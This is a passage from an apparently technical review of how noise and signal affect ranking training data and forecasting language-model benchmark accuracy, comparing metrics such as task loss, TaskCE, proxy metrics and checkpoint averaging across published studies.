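Noise is more clearly connected with decision accuracy, the share of pairs of training collections that small models rank in the same order as large ones. The measure comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai et al., 2025), which trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 text collections, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. To decide which collection in a pair was better, *DataDecide* averaged the scores of three complete runs at 1 billion parameters. Averaging was sensible because the standard deviation between runs reached 2 points for some collections.

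Average scores over ten benchmarks for models with 150 million parameters predicted the right order for about 80% of the pairs. Results varied widely between individual benchmarks. ARC Easy gave reliable rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target runs, while BoolQ rankings were better than chance only when they came from checkpoints of the target runs themselves. Magnusson and colleagues found that low variation between runs and a wide spread of scores partly explained why some benchmarks gave better rankings.

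Heineman and colleagues combined these two properties into the signal-to-noise ratio and tested it on the same 25 collections. They calculated the signal from the final scores of the 25 small models, and the noise from the variation over each model's last five checkpoints, averaged across all 25. They then used small models with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict the order of the collections at one billion parameters.

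Neither signal nor noise alone correlated much with decision accuracy, but their ratio had a correlation of 0.791 (R² = 0.626). An appendix to the paper gives an R² of 0.569 for the same definition of signal. The researchers chose that definition from about 20 candidates because it gave the highest correlation, so the result looks somewhat better than it would on new data. This selection can't account for most of the correlation, since several other simple measures of spread gave an R² between 0.45 and 0.57.

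The shared-denominator problem largely disappears here, because decision accuracy isn't divided by a score. Signal and noise are each divided by a mean score, but those means roughly cancel in their ratio.

### Why ranking depends on signal as well as noise

Suppose the real difference between two small models is Δ points and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The chance of putting the models in the right order is

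P(correct order) = Φ(Δ/(√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because both scores contain noise. With a gap of 2 points and 1 point of noise, the chance is 92%. With a gap of half a point and the same noise, it is only 64%. Cutting the noise to a quarter of a point restores it to 92%, because only the ratio matters.

The formula gives the probability of ranking the small models correctly. Large models may rank differently, because the collection of text that helps small models most may not be the one that helps large models most. A benchmark with a high signal-to-noise ratio can therefore still lead to poor decisions.

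CommonsenseQA and MMLU are a useful comparison because they had nearly equal signal (5.6% and 5.4%) but different noise (1.0% and 0.4%). Heineman and colleagues picked one of the last five checkpoints at random for each model and recalculated decision accuracy from 300 million to one billion parameters. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the results varied less for MMLU.

A developer can also improve a ranking by increasing the signal, meaning the gaps between models' scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues did this by putting part of a worked solution in the prompt, which largely preserved the models' order. With these hints, one answer per problem ranked nearly indistinguishable models as accurately as five answers without them. With one answer per problem, the hints raised Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, by 0.33 on AIME and by 0.27 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set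 of very difficult academic questions. Decision accuracy equals (τ + 1)/2 when there are no ties, so these gains correspond to about 16 and 14 more correctly ordered pairs of models per hundred.

A wide spread in scores between models does not make a numerical forecast more accurate. If the forecast is 76 and the target model scores 70, the error is 6 points whether other models score 69 or 40.

### Good rankings and bad forecasts

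The same benchmark can therefore be good for ranking models but bad for forecasting their performance, or vice versa. The table combines three sets of results from Heineman and colleagues. The signal-to-noise ratio is for models with 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is for predicting the order of those models from models with 150 million parameters. The forecast error is for the 13-billion-parameter target model.

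| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise ratio | Decision accuracy | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 93% | 5.1 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 89% | 1.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 83% | 8.4 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 74% | 0.3 |
| SocialIQA | 5.5 | 55% | 0.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 4.6 | 50% | 10.0 |
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 68% | 2.3 |

ARC-Challenge ranks training data well at small scale, but its forecast is off by more than eight points. SocialIQA has one of the most accurate forecasts, but its small-scale ranking is little better than guessing. TriviaQA has the highest signal-to-noise ratio in the table but only moderate decision accuracy. Its ratio comes from the larger models, while the ranking uses much smaller ones, whose scores may differ less clearly on written trivia answers.

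Developers can also use forecasts to rank competing models. The neural network in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* had a mean absolute error of only 1.99 points, but it predicted the correct final order of the models just 76.6% of the time, compared with about 64% for the standard logistic scaling law.

Fitting a scaling law for each candidate doesn't necessarily improve the choice either. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. One possible reason is that extrapolation amplifies the noise in each candidate's ladder, and comparing small models directly avoids this. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) used the same collections of text to compare other ways of fitting the laws. Its method, based on statistical models of how test-takers answer individual questions, gave more robust estimates, especially on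 lower-quality benchmarks.

Decision accuracy treats every wrongly ordered pair alike, however large the gap in performance between the two. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) points out this weakness while examining how much a decision can lose when an evaluation has a given level of agreement with real outcomes. If a ranking of 25 collections of text swaps only the best two, 299 of the 300 pairs are still in the right order. Decision accuracy is then 99.7%, whether the developer's choice lowers performance by a tenth of a point or ten points.

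## Does a continuous metric make forecasts more accurate?

A continuous metric such as task loss reflects shifts in a model's probabilities even when its answers, and therefore its accuracy, stay the same. Task loss usually gives steadier measurements than accuracy and more reliable rankings of training data, and on most benchmarks it has a smaller relative forecast error. These advantages don't necessarily improve forecasts of accuracy, because two-step forecasts already use task loss, and on several benchmarks most of their error comes from converting the loss into accuracy.

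### What accuracy leaves out

The table shows an invented four-option question at two checkpoints of one training run.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Probability of wrong answer 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Probability of wrong answer 2 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Probability of wrong answer 3 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the correct answer | 1.74 bits | 1.40 bits |
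| Mark | Right | Wrong |

The model gives the correct answer a higher probability at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one, but its mark changes from right to wrong because the probability of one wrong answer rose more.

Near-ties like this one make accuracy noisy. Suppose a test has 500 questions, and 25 of them are so close that the model is equally likely to get them right or wrong at any checkpoint. The number it gets right among those 25 has a standard deviation of 2.5, so the score varies by about 0.5 points, or 1% of a score of 50. If the loss on each of the 500 questions varies independently by 0.08 bits, the average loss varies by less than 0.004 bits, or about 0.3% of a loss of 1.40.

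Accuracy can miss even more of a model's improvement when the model has to write out its answer. A small model may solve almost none of the arithmetic problems in GSM8K while giving the reference solutions a steadily higher probability.

### Bits per byte compared with the usual score

Heineman and colleagues replaced each benchmark's usual score (accuracy, exact match or pass@1) with task loss in bits per byte. Forecast error for the 13-billion-parameter target fell on 73.3% of benchmarks. Decision accuracy, measured by using 150-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of one-billion-parameter models, improved on 90% of benchmarks, though that figure seems to include two on which decision accuracy was unchanged.

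In each pair of columns, the first figure is for the usual score and the second is for bits per byte (BPB).

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise: usual | BPB | Relative forecast error: usual | BPB | Decision accuracy: usual | BPB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 4.3% | 0.4% | 89% | 92% |
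| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 1.4% | 1.0% | 74% | 95% |
| BoolQ | 1.5 | 64.8 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 48% | 62% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% | 60% | 62% |
| Jeopardy (quiz questions) | 20.2 | 22.6 | 3.5% | 18.6% | 82% | 83% |

These forecasts use ladder models with about one billion parameters or fewer. This is probably why the error for GSM8K is 38.6% here but 20.6% with a ladder that extends to 3.2 billion parameters.

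Relative forecast error fell on every mathematics and programming benchmark. It rose only on benchmarks of knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning, and the largest increases were on SQuAD and Jeopardy.

Reducing noise doesn't always make forecasts more accurate. BoolQ's signal-to-noise ratio rose from among the lowest in the study to among the highest, but its forecast error didn't fall, and small models still put only 62% of the pairs of text collections in the right order. With so little noise left, most of the wrongly ordered pairs must be ones whose order really differs between small and large models.

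Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy using the same metric to rank both the small and the large models. A decision accuracy of 95% for bits per byte on MBPP therefore means that the small models' losses predict the order of the large models' losses. It doesn't show which training data will produce the model that passes the most programming tests.

### Forecasting loss is not the same as forecasting accuracy

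The same objection applies to the forecast errors. A developer who wants to know how many GSM8K problems the target model will solve has to convert a bits-per-byte forecast into a number of problems before using it. Heineman and colleagues forecast accuracy with the two-step method, so their bits-per-byte forecast is the result of the first step. Its error is often smaller than the accuracy forecast's because it leaves out the conversion.

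The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise on forecast errors. Replacing accuracy with loss reduces the noise, but it also replaces an S-shaped curve with a power law, which may fit the data better.

Relative errors in loss and accuracy aren't comparable either, because the two quantities have different scales. Even relative errors in loss can be misleading when the benchmarks differ. With the larger ladder, the loss forecasts for three benchmarks missed by almost the same amount:

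| Benchmark | Measured loss (approx. bits per byte) | Error (bits per byte) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.15 | 0.050 | 32% |
| Jeopardy | 0.27 | 0.051 | 19% |
| MedMCQA (medical exam questions) | 0.95 | 0.051 | 5% |

SQuAD and Jeopardy have large relative errors mainly because the target model's loss on them is low. Their accuracy forecasts missed by only 2.8 and 0.6 points.

### Converting a loss error into points

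A developer can convert a loss error into points by multiplying it by the slope of the accuracy curve at the target's loss. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, fitted this curve for MMLU:

Acc(L) = 1.00 − 0.74/(1 + e^(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The 13-billion-parameter target has a loss of about 0.75 bits per byte on MMLU. Near that loss, accuracy changes by about 0.8 points for every 0.01 change in loss. The loss forecast was off by 0.0056, equivalent to an accuracy error of about 0.5 points.

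The next table does the same for six benchmarks. The converted figures appear in neither paper. They come from applying the slopes of Bhagia and colleagues' curves to the errors Heineman and colleagues report with the larger ladder. They are approximate, but at the target's loss each curve gives an accuracy within about four points of the measured accuracy.

| Benchmark | Relative error in loss | Loss error converted to points | Actual error in accuracy (points) |
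|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8% | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | 1.4% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| ARC Easy | 2.9% | 0.7 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 3.2% | 2.3 | 8.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | 8.8% | 2.4 | 0.6 |

On ARC-Challenge, the error in the loss forecast accounts for only about 2 of the 8 points, so at least 6 must come from converting loss to accuracy. On HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA, the accuracy forecast was closer than the loss forecast alone would suggest, so errors in the two steps partly cancelled.

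The loss forecast for GSM Symbolic missed by 0.019 bits per byte, slightly less than the 0.024 for GSM8K. But the accuracy forecast for GSM Symbolic missed by 40 points, compared with 7.5 for GSM8K. Most of that 40-point error must therefore come from converting loss to accuracy, so a steadier or more accurate loss forecast would hardly have helped.

Without an accuracy curve, a developer can compare each forecast's error with the spread between models. Suppose models trained on different data have losses between 0.85 and 0.95 bits per byte and accuracies between 40% and 50%. A loss error of 0.02 and an accuracy error of 2 points are each a fifth of the spread, so the two forecasts are about equally useful for telling the models apart. Judged by relative error, about 2% and 4%, the loss forecast would wrongly appear twice as good. As with signal, the result depends on which models the developer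 includes.

### Why accuracy also depends on the wrong answers

Task loss depends only on the probability a model gives the correct answer, while accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, argue that this is a major reason why accuracy is harder to forecast than loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the correct answer among four options. If the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly, each wrong option has 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it all goes to one wrong option, the model answers incorrectly, even though the loss is the same in both cases.

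To test the argument, Schaeffer and colleagues took models from five families and calculated how closely the score on each individual question followed training compute. They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns probabilities into accuracy:

1. Start with the log-probability of the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
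2. Divide the probability of the correct answer by the total probability of all the listed options. Only about 40% of questions still had a correlation that high.
3. Mark the answer right or wrong. The correlations fell further.

The metrics ranked in the same order, from most to least correlated with compute, in 82% to 90% of the comparisons across benchmarks and model families, depending on the type of correlation.

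Part of the drop at the last stage is an artefact of right-or-wrong marking. If only the 10% of models with the most compute get a question right, its marks follow compute as closely as they can, but their rank correlation with compute is only about 0.52 because all the other models tie at zero. Right-or-wrong marking doesn't explain the larger drop at the second stage, where the score is still continuous.

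A continuous metric therefore isn't necessarily easy to forecast. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It changes smoothly, but it was slightly less correlated with compute than the probability at the second stage, because it too depends on the wrong options. Task loss is regular partly because it doesn't depend on them.

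Averaging over many questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on the score depends on whether either option was close to overtaking the correct one, so these movements don't necessarily cancel. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, so there may be a usable trend. But for a given probability of the correct option, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude, and they left open whether such forecasts would work.

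This argument concerns individual questions, but a forecast needs only the average over a benchmark. If the relationship between correct and wrong options changes in a regular way as models grow, the accuracy curve can account for it. In Bhagia and colleagues' results, the points for loss and accuracy tended to fall on one curve for each benchmark, even though the ladder models differed in size and training duration. However, the relationship may change beyond the range of the ladder models, which puts the forecast at risk.

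### A loss that includes the wrong answers

Bhagia and colleagues tested a metric that does include the wrong options, which they call TaskCE (task cross-entropy). For each question it is

L_correct + log Σ e^(−L_k)

where L_k is the loss on option k and the sum covers all the options. The benchmark's TaskCE is the average over its questions. If a model finds two options equally likely, TaskCE is log 2, or about 0.69. It falls as the correct option pulls ahead of the others.

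The table gives the errors, in points, of complete accuracy forecasts for the 7-billion-parameter target. It also includes forecasts based on the loss on C4, a collection of general web text.

| Benchmark | Task loss | TaskCE | C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.4 | 13.1 | 0.9 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| PIQA | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
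| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| SocialIQA | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| OpenBookQA | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 5.1 | 2.0 |

TaskCE did better than task loss on four benchmarks and worse on the other four. It did worst against task loss on MMLU, where its relative error was 18.3%, compared with 1.3% for task loss. Bhagia and colleagues prefer task loss because they give more weight to the results on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions.

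TaskCE was slightly better than task loss at the second step. With the target's true value in place of a forecast, the average relative error in accuracy was 2.75% for TaskCE and 3.6% for task loss. This supports the view that wrong answers contain information about accuracy. But TaskCE varies over such a narrow range that small errors in forecasting it become large errors in the accuracy forecast. On PIQA, it is 0.69 for a model that guesses and 0.65 for one that scores 83%, so an error of 0.01 can move the accuracy forecast by about 8 points.

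The formula fitted to TaskCE also tended to make errors in the same direction for particular ladder models, such as those of one size with the shortest training. This suggests that the formula for task loss has the wrong shape for TaskCE. However, the TaskCE forecasts also used a different accuracy curve and only the last half of each training run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the metric.

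### Loss on general text

C4 loss had the lowest mean error for both the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter targets, although it contains no information about the benchmarks' questions. For the 13-billion-parameter target, its mean error was 3.5 points, compared with 4.2 for task loss and 5.3 for TaskCE.

This advantage comes entirely from the two ARC benchmarks. Without them, task loss has a mean error of 2.0 points for both targets, while C4 loss has a mean error of 2.4 points for the smaller target and 3.9 for the larger. Bhagia and colleagues suggest that C4 may contain text on the same subjects as some of the benchmarks. They also doubt the good result on OpenBookQA, which has only 500 questions, because the curve fitted the ladder models poorly.

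General loss is unlikely to work as well for specialised subjects, or for comparing models trained on different data. Models trained on different datasets can have the same loss on web pages but differ in mathematical ability. Bhagia and colleagues therefore recommend using a task-specific loss by default and suggest trying alternatives when it is noisy.

### Leaving out the loss

Krajewski and colleagues prefer to predict accuracy directly from compute. Their forecasts, which used no continuous metric, missed by 5.6 points on GSM8K and 1.7 points on HumanEval.

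Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion when they tried to forecast accuracy directly from size and data. They report average errors of more than 30 points, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted accuracy didn't depend on model size at all. But they estimated seven constants from the final scores of 16 ladder models, while Krajewski and colleagues estimated only two constants per benchmark and extrapolated much less far. The number of constants and the distance to the target may therefore explain the conflicting results better than whether the forecast used a loss.

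### Metrics based on expert solutions

A newer approach measures how closely a model follows a complete worked solution instead of only the final answer. Patel and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, run a model once over a solution written by an expert, who can be a person or a stronger model. At each token, they record statistics about the model's predictions and then calculate a weighted average:

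proxy metric = Σ(mₜ × wₜ) ÷ Σwₜ

Here mₜ is a statistic at token t and wₜ is the weight of that token. One statistic is top-5 accuracy, which is 1 if the expert's token is among the model's five most likely tokens and 0 otherwise. Even a right-or-wrong statistic like this becomes nearly continuous when averaged over thousands of tokens. Another statistic is the margin between the most likely token and the expert's token, which partly reflects competition from wrong alternatives. The weights can emphasise, for example, rare tokens or tokens the model is uncertain about. Ten statistics and eight weighting schemes give 80 proxy metrics.

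The researchers first used these metrics to rank the same 18 reasoning models. Loss on general web text had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 with these models' benchmark scores. The researchers chose or trained each ranking method on four of the six benchmarks and tested it on the other two. A combination of all the metrics had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true scores, and the best single metric chosen this way reached 0.54. The comparison with loss favours the combination because, unlike loss, it was trained on other benchmark scores from many of the same models.

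Their test on the 25 collections of training text is more relevant to choosing data. They tried to predict how the one-billion-parameter models would rank by average accuracy on ten benchmarks. This avoids the weakness in Heineman and colleagues' comparison, because the final ranking uses accuracy rather than loss. The best proxy metric ordered more than 85% of pairs correctly with about 1/100,000 of the target's compute. Ranking small models by their own accuracy needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well. The researchers picked this metric from the 80 after seeing the results, so it may do somewhat worse on new collections.

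### Where the proxy metrics did not win

Patel and colleagues also tested how well a proxy metric predicts accuracy later in a single training run. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve to checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a 7-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict accuracy at step 1.4 million, about 18 times further into training. They repeated the test with general text loss and with compute in place of the proxy metric. The table gives the errors in points.

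| Benchmark | Proxy metric | General text loss | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| SocialIQA | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

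The proxy metric had less than half the average error of either alternative, but it was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. The paper describes it as comparable to the best method on the other five, which is fair for SocialIQA, PIQA and BoolQ but not for ARC Easy and OpenBookQA, where it missed by about 5 and 7 points and another method was almost exactly right. Each error comes from a single final checkpoint, so some of the near-perfect results are probably luck.

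This experiment tests only the conversion from a metric to accuracy. In a real forecast, a developer would know the compute in advance but would also have to predict the proxy metric's value at the end of training. In a separate test on six reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated proxy metrics to about four times the compute, with an average error of 3% of each metric's range. This error would probably grow over a longer extrapolation, and it would add to the conversion error.

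All of the pretraining forecasts come from one model's training run, so we don't yet know whether the same curves hold across model sizes, as a ladder forecast requires. The best metric also differed between benchmarks and between uses, so a developer would need earlier results to choose one. On AIME, which has only 30 problems, a proxy metric's forecast error during later training was about three times the average for the other benchmarks, so even these smoother measurements can be noisy on a small test.

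## Does averaging or choosing questions make forecasts more accurate?

A developer who needs to forecast a model's accuracy can try to measure accuracy with less noise by averaging several checkpoints, dropping unreliable questions, adding more questions, or estimating the model's ability from a few well-chosen ones. In the main test of checkpoint averaging, the median forecast error fell by about a quarter, but some large errors didn't change and one tripled. Most studies of choosing questions have measured how well the chosen questions rank models, but one that forecast the performance of a much larger model roughly halved the error.

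### Averaging the last checkpoints

Heineman and colleagues repeated their forecasts for the 13-billion-parameter model after replacing each ladder model's final score with the average score of its last five checkpoints. This test keeps the questions, the ladder and the target the same, unlike a comparison between benchmarks.

The error fell on 20 of the 30 benchmarks, but many of the changes were tiny. The 20 seem to include ARC Easy, where the published error is 5.13 points both before and after. On four others, the error fell by only 0.01 points. The table shows how widely the results varied.

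| Benchmark | Error with final checkpoints (points) | Error with the last five averaged (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva MATH 500 | 17.4 | 1.8 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 3.9 |
| BoolQ | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 8.4 | 8.4 |
| GSM Symbolic | 39.9 | 38.9 |
| WinoGrande | 10.0 | 10.8 |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| GSM Symbolic P1 (with an added condition) | 27.2 | 83.6 |

Over all 30 benchmarks, the median error fell from 4.1 to 3.1 points, but the mean error rose from 9.2 to 10.1, entirely because of one benchmark, GSM Symbolic P1. The paper doesn't report these medians and means, but they can be calculated from its full results.

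The target model scored about 15 on GSM Symbolic P1, but averaging moved the forecast from about 42 to about 99. A small change in the ladder scores can shift the forecast this much only if those scores barely constrain the curve. A forecast that moves this easily can also land near the right answer by luck, which may explain the improvement on Minerva MATH 500.

On ARC-Challenge, the forecast barely changed. Fluctuation between checkpoints therefore can't explain much of its eight-point error, although random differences between training runs still might.

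On GSM8K, averaging halved the error in the accuracy forecast but left the error in the loss forecast at about 0.024 bits per byte, so the gain must have come from converting loss into accuracy better. Averaging reduced the error in the loss forecast on only 11 of the 30 benchmarks. Task loss is already steady, so there is little noise to remove. Averaging may even increase the error slightly, because it includes checkpoints from before the end of training, when the loss was usually a little higher.

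### Five checkpoints or five training runs

Checkpoints of one run share the same initialisation and data order. Suppose this shared luck shifts all of a run's scores with a standard deviation of r points, and each checkpoint adds an independent fluctuation of c points. The average of k checkpoints then has

variance = r² + c²/k

Averaging more checkpoints reduces c²/k but not r². The table assumes r and c are both 1 point. Its last column applies the noise to the earlier straight-line example, in which the target has 100 times the compute of the largest ladder model.

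| What the developer averages for each ladder model | Noise in the score (points) | Ladder error in the forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Five checkpoints of one run | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Twenty checkpoints of one run | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| One checkpoint from each of five runs | 0.6 | 1.6 |

Averaging five independent readings would cut the noise by 55%, but averaging five checkpoints of one run cuts it by only 23%. The real gain is probably even smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints also share some of their fluctuation. Checkpoints further apart are more independent, but the earlier ones come from a less trained model.

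Repeating only the smallest ladder model's training run takes far less compute than training every ladder model five times. In the straight-line example, the smallest model's score has a weight of −1.4 in the forecast, and training it takes about a thirtieth of the largest ladder model's compute. Averaging ten runs of it would lower the ladder error by about 15%, and the extra runs would take less than a third of the compute of one more run of the largest model.

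Averaging made little difference to rankings. Heineman and colleagues write that it improved decision accuracy on all but two benchmarks. However, their full results for task loss, with both small and large models averaged, show gains on 12 benchmarks, losses on six and no change on the other 12. The largest gain on a single benchmark was 1.6 points, on HellaSwag.

Averaging helped more consistently in predicting, from training runs stopped early, which model would be ahead at the end. The method was an exponential moving average, which combines each new score with the running average of earlier ones and so gives recent scores more weight. It predicted the final order better than a single checkpoint did at almost every point in training.

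### What averaging the target changes

A developer can also average the scores of the target model's last few checkpoints. This changes the score the forecast is judged against but leaves the fitted curve the same. Suppose the forecast is 69 and the last five checkpoints score 69, 70, 67, 68 and 66. The error is 1 point against their average of 68 and 3 points against the final checkpoint. The 1-point error is better evidence about the forecasting method, but a developer who releases the final checkpoint still gets a model that scores 66.

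Heineman and colleagues averaged the target's checkpoints in both versions of their test, so the changes in error came only from the ladder.

A developer comparing two runs at the same steps can average over a much longer stretch of training, because both runs improve over that stretch and most of the improvement cancels in the difference. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* tests each model every 1,000 steps and averages the results over the second half of training. It calls a gain stable if its mean over those checkpoints is larger than its standard deviation. In a ladder, the same long average would lower every model's score and could bend the curve.

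### Keeping only the most reliable subjects

Some of MMLU's 57 subjects distinguish models more reliably than others. Heineman and colleagues calculated each subject's signal-to-noise ratio, then built a smaller test by adding subjects in order from the highest ratio to the lowest. With 16 subjects, the test had a higher ratio than the full MMLU, and its decision accuracy was 2.6 percentage points higher. They did the same with AutoBencher, a set of about 33,000 questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Using six of its topics gave a decision accuracy 5 percentage points higher than using the full set. With 25 collections of training text, which form 300 pairs, these gains mean ordering about 8 and 15 more pairs correctly.

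The paper's introduction describes such subsets as improving forecasts as well as rankings. But the forecasting experiment showed only that they reduced the noise in the target model's score. It didn't measure whether the forecasts became more accurate. The target's noise is usually a small part of the forecast error, so reducing it is little evidence that they did.

The gain in decision accuracy may also be overestimated, because the paper doesn't describe testing the chosen subjects on models that weren't used to choose them. An average MMLU subject has only about 250 questions, so its signal-to-noise ratio is uncertain. If 25 models were equally good at a subject, chance alone would spread their scores over a range of about 3.9 standard deviations. The subject would then have a ratio of about 3.9, even though the scores reflected no real difference between the models. Among 57 subjects,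 some would have much higher ratios by luck. A developer could check for this by choosing subjects using half of the text collections and measuring decision accuracy on the other half.

Choosing by low noise alone would be worse than choosing by signal-to-noise ratio, because it can favor tests on which models are guessing. Haupt and colleagues point out that the variance of a right-or-wrong score is largest when a model answers half the questions correctly. A model guessing on a four-option test has a lower variance, 0.19 per question instead of 0.25, but its score contains no useful information. The signal-to-noise ratio partly avoids this problem because models that are all guessing have similar scores, which makes the signal small too.

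Low ratios might identify subjects with badly written questions. Earlier researchers who checked MMLU's answer key found 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors. Ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, because a random choice of 20 subjects would include about seven of the subjects with errors.

A selected subset also measures something different from the full test. If the 16 subjects lean towards science, a forecast of their average isn't a forecast of the MMLU score that the developer will publish.

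Madaan and colleagues also tested selecting individual questions by item discrimination, the correlation between models' results on one question and their overall scores. They calculated it on weaker models and then checked it on the 14 strongest of their 70 models. Many questions that separated the weak models did not separate the strong ones, which all got them right. Other questions separated the strong models even though every weak model got them wrong. Removing up to 20% of the questions, starting with the least discriminating, made the strong models' scores slightly steadier but also shifted them. A ladder forecast also goes from weak models to strong ones, so a developer who keeps the questions that work best for the ladder may drop those that matter most for the target.

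### Choosing questions that can be forecast

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, did measure forecast error. Their method, from the company ByteDance, selects questions by how predictably the small models improve on them, and then converts the result back to the full benchmark:

1. Each small model answers each question 100 times. The share of correct answers is its pass rate on that question.
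2. A clustering program groups questions whose pass rates rise in a similar way as the models grow, with at least about ten questions in a group.
3. For each group, the researchers fit the curve y(C) = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c). Here C is compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score rises, and c lowers the highest score it can reach.
4. They discard groups that hardly improve or whose curve levels off too low. The remaining groups form the predictable subset.
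5. They forecast the target's score on this subset, then use a smooth curve to convert it into a score on the full benchmark.

Because of the last step, the forecast is for the whole benchmark rather than only the predictable subset. If an existing model scores 60% on the subset and 50% on the whole benchmark, a forecast of 60% on the subset becomes about 50% overall. The predictable subset contained 94% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but only 53% of those in BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks.

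The researchers used eight small models to forecast the scores of a model with 70 billion parameters on eight benchmarks.

| Method | Mean error (points) | Largest error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training or validation loss first, then accuracy | 5.3 | 9.4 |
| One direct curve per benchmark | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| Separate curves for groups of questions | 2.2 | 5.3 |
| Groups, predictable subset and conversion | 1.6 | 2.7 |

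The complete method did better than the direct curve on six of the eight benchmarks and worse on TriviaQA and MBPP. The result depends heavily on how the program forms the groups. With four other clustering methods, the mean error was between about 2.5 and 3.4 points, little better than the direct curve and sometimes worse. The researchers compared the clustering methods on the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the advantage of their preferred one may not hold on a new target.

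They also reused the groups for a model with a different architecture, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The mean error over seven benchmarks was 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for the direct curve, but the largest error was slightly higher than the direct curve's.

It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from reducing noise. Asking each question 100 times removes most of the randomness in the answers, but another method in the comparison also used 100 attempts and had a mean error of 5.0 points. That method forecast the pass rate instead of the usual score, so the two aren't fully comparable. Still, Xu and colleagues attribute their success mainly to fitting different curves to questions of different difficulty, which would help even if the scores contained no noise.

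### Adding more questions

As with BoolQ, adding questions can't remove noise that many answers share. Suppose that, from checkpoint to checkpoint, shared changes in a model's answers produce 0.5 points of noise and independent changes produce 2 points on a test of 100 questions. The total noise is then 2.1 points. It falls to 0.8 points with 1,000 questions and to 0.54 with 10,000, but never below 0.5.

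Heineman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew random subsets from six benchmarks. All six improved up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. AutoBencher's signal-to-noise ratio reached a turning point at about 2,000 questions. Its full set of more than 30,000 questions was still noisier than 300 questions from ARC Easy. A sample of 1,000 ARC Easy questions also gave better decision accuracy than all 14,000 MMLU questions.

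On AutoBencher, many of the 13-billion-parameter model's answers must have changed together between checkpoints, as they do on BoolQ. The model scored about 52, with checkpoint noise of 1.3% of that score, or about 0.7 points. If its answers to the 33,000 questions had changed independently, the noise could not have exceeded 0.3 points.

Adding problems to a short benchmark such as HumanEval, which has 164, can still be worthwhile. But these results concern noise and rankings, so they don't show how much the extra problems would improve a forecast.

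### Averaging over several benchmarks

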